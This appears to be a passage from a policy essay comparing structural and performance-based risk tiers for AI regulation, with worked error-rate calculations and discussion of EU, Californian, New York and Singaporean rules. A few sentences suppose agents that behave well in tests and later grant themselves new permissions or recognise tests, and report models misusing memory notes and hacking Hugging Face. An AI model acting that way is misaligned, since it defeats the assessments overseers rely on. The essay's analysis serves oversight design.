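Better models don't make a structural rule obsolete, as they do a test, because a system either keeps a long-term memory or doesn't, however capable its model is. The rule's weakness is that products change. In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT with a small share of users. By April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a paying user's whole conversation history, and a lighter version reached free users that June. Google turned on a similar feature in Gemini by default in August 2025, starting in some countries. Products also began to do more work in the background. ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks in January 2025, and in September it began offering some subscribers research done overnight.

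Under ARC, any system with long-term memory falls in the high tier. This rule covered a small and unusual group when few products had such memory, but it would cover nearly all of today's leading chat assistants.

This matters because regulators have limited time. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 systems, can carry out 100 inspections a year, and puts every system with long-term memory in the high tier. If 50 systems have long-term memory, it can inspect each of them twice a year. If 800 have it, it can inspect each only once every eight years. Being in the high tier then brings little attention, even though the rule hasn't changed, and the regulator will be tempted to rewrite the rule so that fewer systems qualify.

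A tier can fill up without any drift. If long-term memory makes each of these assistants more dangerous, 800 systems need more care than before, and the rule classifies them correctly. The experiments on memory suggest that this is partly true, since the same model behaved worse with some kinds of notes. But they also showed large differences between memory designs, so a tier that treats all long-term memories alike will contain more and more systems that don't belong there.

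People can come to use an AI product more autonomously even if its developer doesn't change it. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users turned approvals off in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Suppose these were the only two groups and each person used the product equally often. If experienced people went from 10% of users to 60%, the share of sessions without approvals would rise from about 22% to about 32%, even though the software, its default settings and each group's habits stayed the same. A risk rating made at launch would become less accurate every month.

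Unlike a memory tier filling up, this is a change in how people supervise the system, so the risk may well have changed too. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which may make up for some of the missing approvals. The study compared people with different amounts of experience, and those who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have been more willing to trust it from the start. If so, the rate among today's newcomers may not double as they gain experience.

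NIH's treatment of K-12 suggests how a regulator could revise a tier that holds too many systems without raising the threshold. NIH exempted a particular host after people had studied it, and kept the controls on toxin genes. An AI regulator could likewise exempt a particular memory design, such as one that cannot store permission to skip approvals, once experiments had shown that it did not make agents less safe. Other long-term memory designs would stay in the high tier until someone produced similar evidence. The exemption would have to lapse if the developer changed the memory design, and probably also if the developer changed the model, since some Claude models misused their notes far more than others.

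## Can the two methods be combined?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use more than one criterion to decide which AI models need extra safeguards. They mostly start with the amount of computation used in training, then add test results, revenue or the number of users. Singapore's guidance for agents starts with how an organisation has set up the agent.

### The EU's two routes to "systemic risk"

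The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The July 2026 text of Article 51, which includes that year's amendments, keeps the same threshold.

*Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. Above the threshold, the developer must therefore show that the model does not present systemic risk, while below it the Commission must show that the model does.

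Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model: its number of parameters, training data, computation, types of input and output, test results, reach in the European market and number of registered users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Autonomy and tool access appear only under test results, as part of judging what the model can do. Recital 111, which explains the reasoning behind the rule, mentions them separately, alongside the training data and the number of users. Neither passage specifies how much weight to give them, or mentions memory, continuous operation or approval steps.

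A designation also applies to a model, but customers often choose which tools the model can use, so the same designation covers both the chat assistant and the always-on agent. The Act has separate risk categories for systems, but these mostly depend on a system's purpose, such as border control, rather than on how it is built.

Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises every time someone releases a better model, while the fixed 10²⁵ figure covers more and more models that are behind the frontier. Under a purely relative standard, however, a dangerous model could leave the tier just because competitors had overtaken it.

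The EU's code of practice goes further in mixing criteria. Its safety chapter has separate lists for a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and its "affordances", which include access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. Developers who sign the code have to consider all three lists when they look for risks. The European Commission singles out several of these items as the ones that matter for agents. But the code's tiers must still refer to capabilities, so structural properties affect the analysis more than they affect the tier.

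### California, New York and Singapore

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover "frontier models", which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
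| Other criteria | The Commission can designate models under Annex XIII | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties |
| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

High revenue means that a company can afford the paperwork, though it doesn't make the company's model dangerous. Suppose a company with revenue of $400 million trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, it has to report safety incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. If its revenue were above the Act's threshold, it would also have to publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. A large developer can't get below the threshold by splitting itself up, because the law counts its affiliates' revenue.

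Once a company exceeds both the computation and revenue thresholds, New York law leaves the performance-based part of the classification to the company. It must define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, possibly in several tiers, and explain which safeguards follow. If it materially changes this framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

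The RAISE Act does use one structural property, human oversight, in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight", if the attack could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the user had approved each step without reading it, whether the attack qualified would depend largely on how "meaningful" was interpreted. But a company that builds an always-on agent on someone else's model hasn't trained a frontier model, so neither state would treat it as a frontier developer.

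New York has already changed its thresholds. The original act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A version signed in March 2026 follows California's definition of a model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the new version defines large developers by revenue instead of computation. Registration of large developers has opened, and in November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

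California may also revise its rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists which companies the law should cover as a choice California still has to make.

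Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is much closer to a structural scheme. It is voluntary and has no computation threshold. Organisations are meant to assess what data an agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions are reversible and how independently it works, and then limit its tools and permissions before deploying it. Unlike the American laws, the framework covers companies that build on someone else's model. But it has no fixed tiers, so two organisations could assess the same agent and choose quite different safeguards.

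### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers can use training computation as an early warning, because a common rule of thumb, cited by Osogami, gives a rough total in advance:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵. It is over the European line and under the American ones. A performance test can't give this kind of warning, because there has to be a model to test. New York's law uses the advantage by covering developers who intend to use enough computation, as well as those who already have.

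The estimate was a good guide to ability when most language models had the same basic architecture and differed mainly in size and training data. It works less well now that models also gain ability from computation during use. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. If the same model first spends a million tokens trying out different plans, it does a thousand times as much work and may solve a problem that it would otherwise fail, even though its training computation is the same.

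Osogami also regards 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as arbitrary and without a scientific basis, but concedes that nobody yet has a better way to evaluate existential risks. California's legislators seem to have had similar doubts. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes their finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. Regulators can probably still use computation to decide whom to talk to first, but it is a poor basis for exempting a model from testing.

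### Three ways to combine the methods

A regulator could combine structural and performance tiers in at least three ways:

- **A testing gate.** Structural properties decide which systems need tests, and only systems that also exceed the performance threshold go into the high tier.
- **The higher tier.** Each system gets a structural tier and a performance tier, and the stricter one applies.
- **A grid.** The two results stay separate, and each combination has its own safeguards.

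The example of 1,000 systems, 20 of them dangerous, shows how much these combinations differ. As before, the structural rule catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, and the performance rule catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. We also assume that the two rules' errors are independent.

Under the gate, a dangerous system reaches the high tier only if both rules flag it, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. The gate therefore misses 20 × 0.46 = 9.2 dangerous systems, more than either rule would miss alone. False alarms fall to 980 × 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 15. The gate also reduces testing, since only the 312 systems with risky properties need a test.

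Under the higher-tier design, a dangerous system ends up in the low tier only if both rules miss it. The expected number of misses is 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8, but the expected number of false alarms is 980 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 328. With only two tiers, the regulator can skip testing the 312 systems that the structural rule has already put in the high tier, but has to test the other 688. Those tests catch 1.2 dangerous systems on average, which is a small return for that much testing unless many of the 688 share a model and can share its results.

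If *F* is again the cost of a false alarm, and tests are free, the cheapest rule is:

| Cost of a miss | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Under 1.4*F* | Flag nothing |
| 1.4*F* to 29*F* | Gate |
| 29*F* to 39*F* | Performance alone |
| 39*F* to 815*F* | Higher tier |
| Over 815*F* | Flag everything |

With these numbers, the structural rule is never the cheapest, because whenever it costs less than the performance rule, the higher-tier design costs less than both. The calculation leaves out the structural rule's main advantage, which is that it needs no tests.

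The gate is also easier to game than the higher-tier design. To avoid the high tier under the gate, a developer only has to game whichever rule is easier, rather than both.

A grid makes the same mistakes as the two rules behind it, but it can make the false alarms cheaper. With the same invented rates, the systems would be spread out like this:

| | Below the performance threshold | Above it |
|---|---|---|
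| **Few risky properties** | 652 systems, 0.8 dangerous: basic records | 36 systems, 1.2 dangerous: filters on harmful answers, protection against theft |
| **Risky properties** | 286 systems, 7.2 dangerous: enforced approvals, narrow permissions | 26 systems, 10.8 dangerous: all of these, plus constant monitoring |

A single high tier would treat the systems in the bottom right and bottom left alike, although about 42% of the first group are dangerous, compared with 2.5% of the second. Under the grid, the agent that waters a greenhouse gets limits on its permissions but no filters against questions about pathogens, and a chat assistant with expert knowledge of viruses gets the filters. Biosafety officials make a similar separation when they assign a risk group to an organism and a containment level to a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's tiers instead add autonomy, generality and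 intelligence together, so the final number doesn't show which of them a safeguard should address.

Suppose the partial safeguards in the grid's bottom-left and top-right cells cost a tenth as much as the full set. The grid's false alarms would then cost about as much as 46 false alarms with full safeguards, compared with 328 under the higher-tier design. That makes the grid by far the best of the three designs if partial safeguards are good enough for the 8.4 dangerous systems that get them. This is a big assumption, since some of those systems fall below the performance threshold only because the test missed what they can do, and an approval button won't stop a very capable model from giving dangerous advice.

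A grid is also more work to write. Four performance levels and three structural levels make 12 combinations, and somebody has to choose safeguards for each before any system needs them.

### What if both methods miss the same systems?

The figure of 0.8 misses depends heavily on the two rules missing systems independently. In practice, one fault can affect both. If a developer wrongly documents that an agent has no internet access, the structural assessor records the wrong answer and the tester may leave the internet out of the test. A capable agent might also behave well in tests and later give itself new permissions, which would make both assessments too low.

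Let *m* and *n* be the two rules' chances of missing a dangerous system, here 0.1 and 0.4, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

*mn* + *ρ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*n*(1 − *n*)).

With *ρ* = 0, this is 4%. With *ρ* = 0.2, it is about 7%, and the expected number of misses under the higher-tier design rises from 0.8 to 1.4. The table gives the extremes, with misses before false alarms:

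| Design | Independent errors | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 9.2 and 15 | 8 and 49 | 10 and 0 |
| Higher tier | 0.8 and 328 | 2 and 294 | 0 and 343 |

When the two methods' errors overlap as much as possible, the gate does exactly as well as the performance rule alone, and the higher-tier design does exactly as well as the structural rule alone, so the regulator pays for a second method that doesn't improve the results.

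The two methods may also miss fewer of the same systems than chance would predict. Structural rules miss a chat assistant with dangerous knowledge, which tests are good at catching. Tests of a model alone miss an agent with a harmful note in its memory, which a structural rule would probably flag. Combining the methods may therefore work well for ordinary misuse and careless deployment, and worst for a capable agent that recognises tests. Nobody has measured how often both methods miss the same system. A regulator could start by having separate teams do the two assessments, with neither team relying on the developer's description of the system until it had checked that description itself.

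### Tracking systems along dimensions

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, think that any fixed set of boxes will fit AI systems badly, since the systems keep changing after someone has classified them. They propose "dimensional governance", which follows each system along three continuous scales:

- **Decision authority** is how far the system, rather than a person, makes the decisions.
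- **Process autonomy** is how far it runs without human intervention.
- **Accountability** is how responsibility is divided when something goes wrong.

Autonomy and authority can change independently. A bank's program that flags suspected fraud for staff to review may run all day by itself but has little authority. If the bank lets it decline payments, its authority increases while its autonomy stays the same.

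Engin and Hand are most persuasive on changes that don't show up in a system's design. Suppose a hospital introduces a diagnostic program as an adviser, and doctors overrule it in 20% of cases. A year later they overrule it in 2%. Its software and official role are the same, but in practice it now makes most of the decisions. The hospital could detect this from a log of how often doctors disagree with the program, but not from a structural form. The log wouldn't show whether doctors had become careless or the program had become better, so the hospital would also need to check some cases in which doctors agreed with the program.

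Certain points on these scales would trigger new kinds of oversight. For example, when people can no longer check every output, the organisation should switch to checking samples. Engin and Hand want regulators to be able to move these thresholds as systems change, much as lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale but adjust the score needed for a loan. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because lenders often lower the required score in good times to win more business, and an AI company could relax its thresholds for the same reason. Engin and Hand also mention autism, where changes to the diagnostic threshold directly affected how many people had a diagnosis. Those changes may have been justified, but they show how much moving a threshold can alter the results even when the people being classified have not changed.

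The main objection to dimensional governance is that legal duties need clear boundaries. A company has to know before a release whether it must register, and a court can't fine it for being partway along a scale of autonomy. Engin and Hand largely accept this. They warn that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty, and they would keep categories such as the AI Act's as "regulatory anchors" while tracking systems continuously within each one. They also admit that there is no standard way to measure where a system falls on the scales.

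With those concessions, the disagreement is fairly small. Any tier based on a score already divides a continuous scale. Engin and Hand add the advice to keep measuring the system after it has been assigned a tier, and to watch how close it is getting to the next one.

### When to assess a system again

Existing laws mostly let developers decide when a change is big enough to matter. In New York, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides what is substantial. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a similar rule in California. The European Commission advises that a high-risk system may need a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. The American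 rules cover changes to the model, so a customer who gives an agent long-term memory does not trigger them.

A combined scheme could be more specific, because different changes affect different halves of the assessment:

- **A new model or more computation at the time of use** can change what the system is able to do, so the developer should repeat the performance tests.
- **A new permission or the loss of an approval step** changes the structural tier immediately. The developer should update the form before the change goes live, and repeat the tests if the agent can now do something irreversible.
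- **Long-term memory** calls for both. Tests with an empty memory say little about an agent that has been taking notes for months, so the developer should test it with realistic notes and do so again as they build up.

Small changes can add up to a substantial one. An agent that gains one tool a week has 52 new tools after a year, even though each version adds only one. A regulator can catch this by comparing each version with the last one assessed instead of the one before it.

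Reassessing the agent every week would be impractical, though. A company could instead ask for an assessment of the widest set of tools, permissions and memory it expects to use. It could make any change within those limits without a new assessment, and an automatic log would show if the agent went outside them. The company would have to accept a tier based on the riskiest version within those limits, which gives it a reason not to ask for wider limits than it needs.
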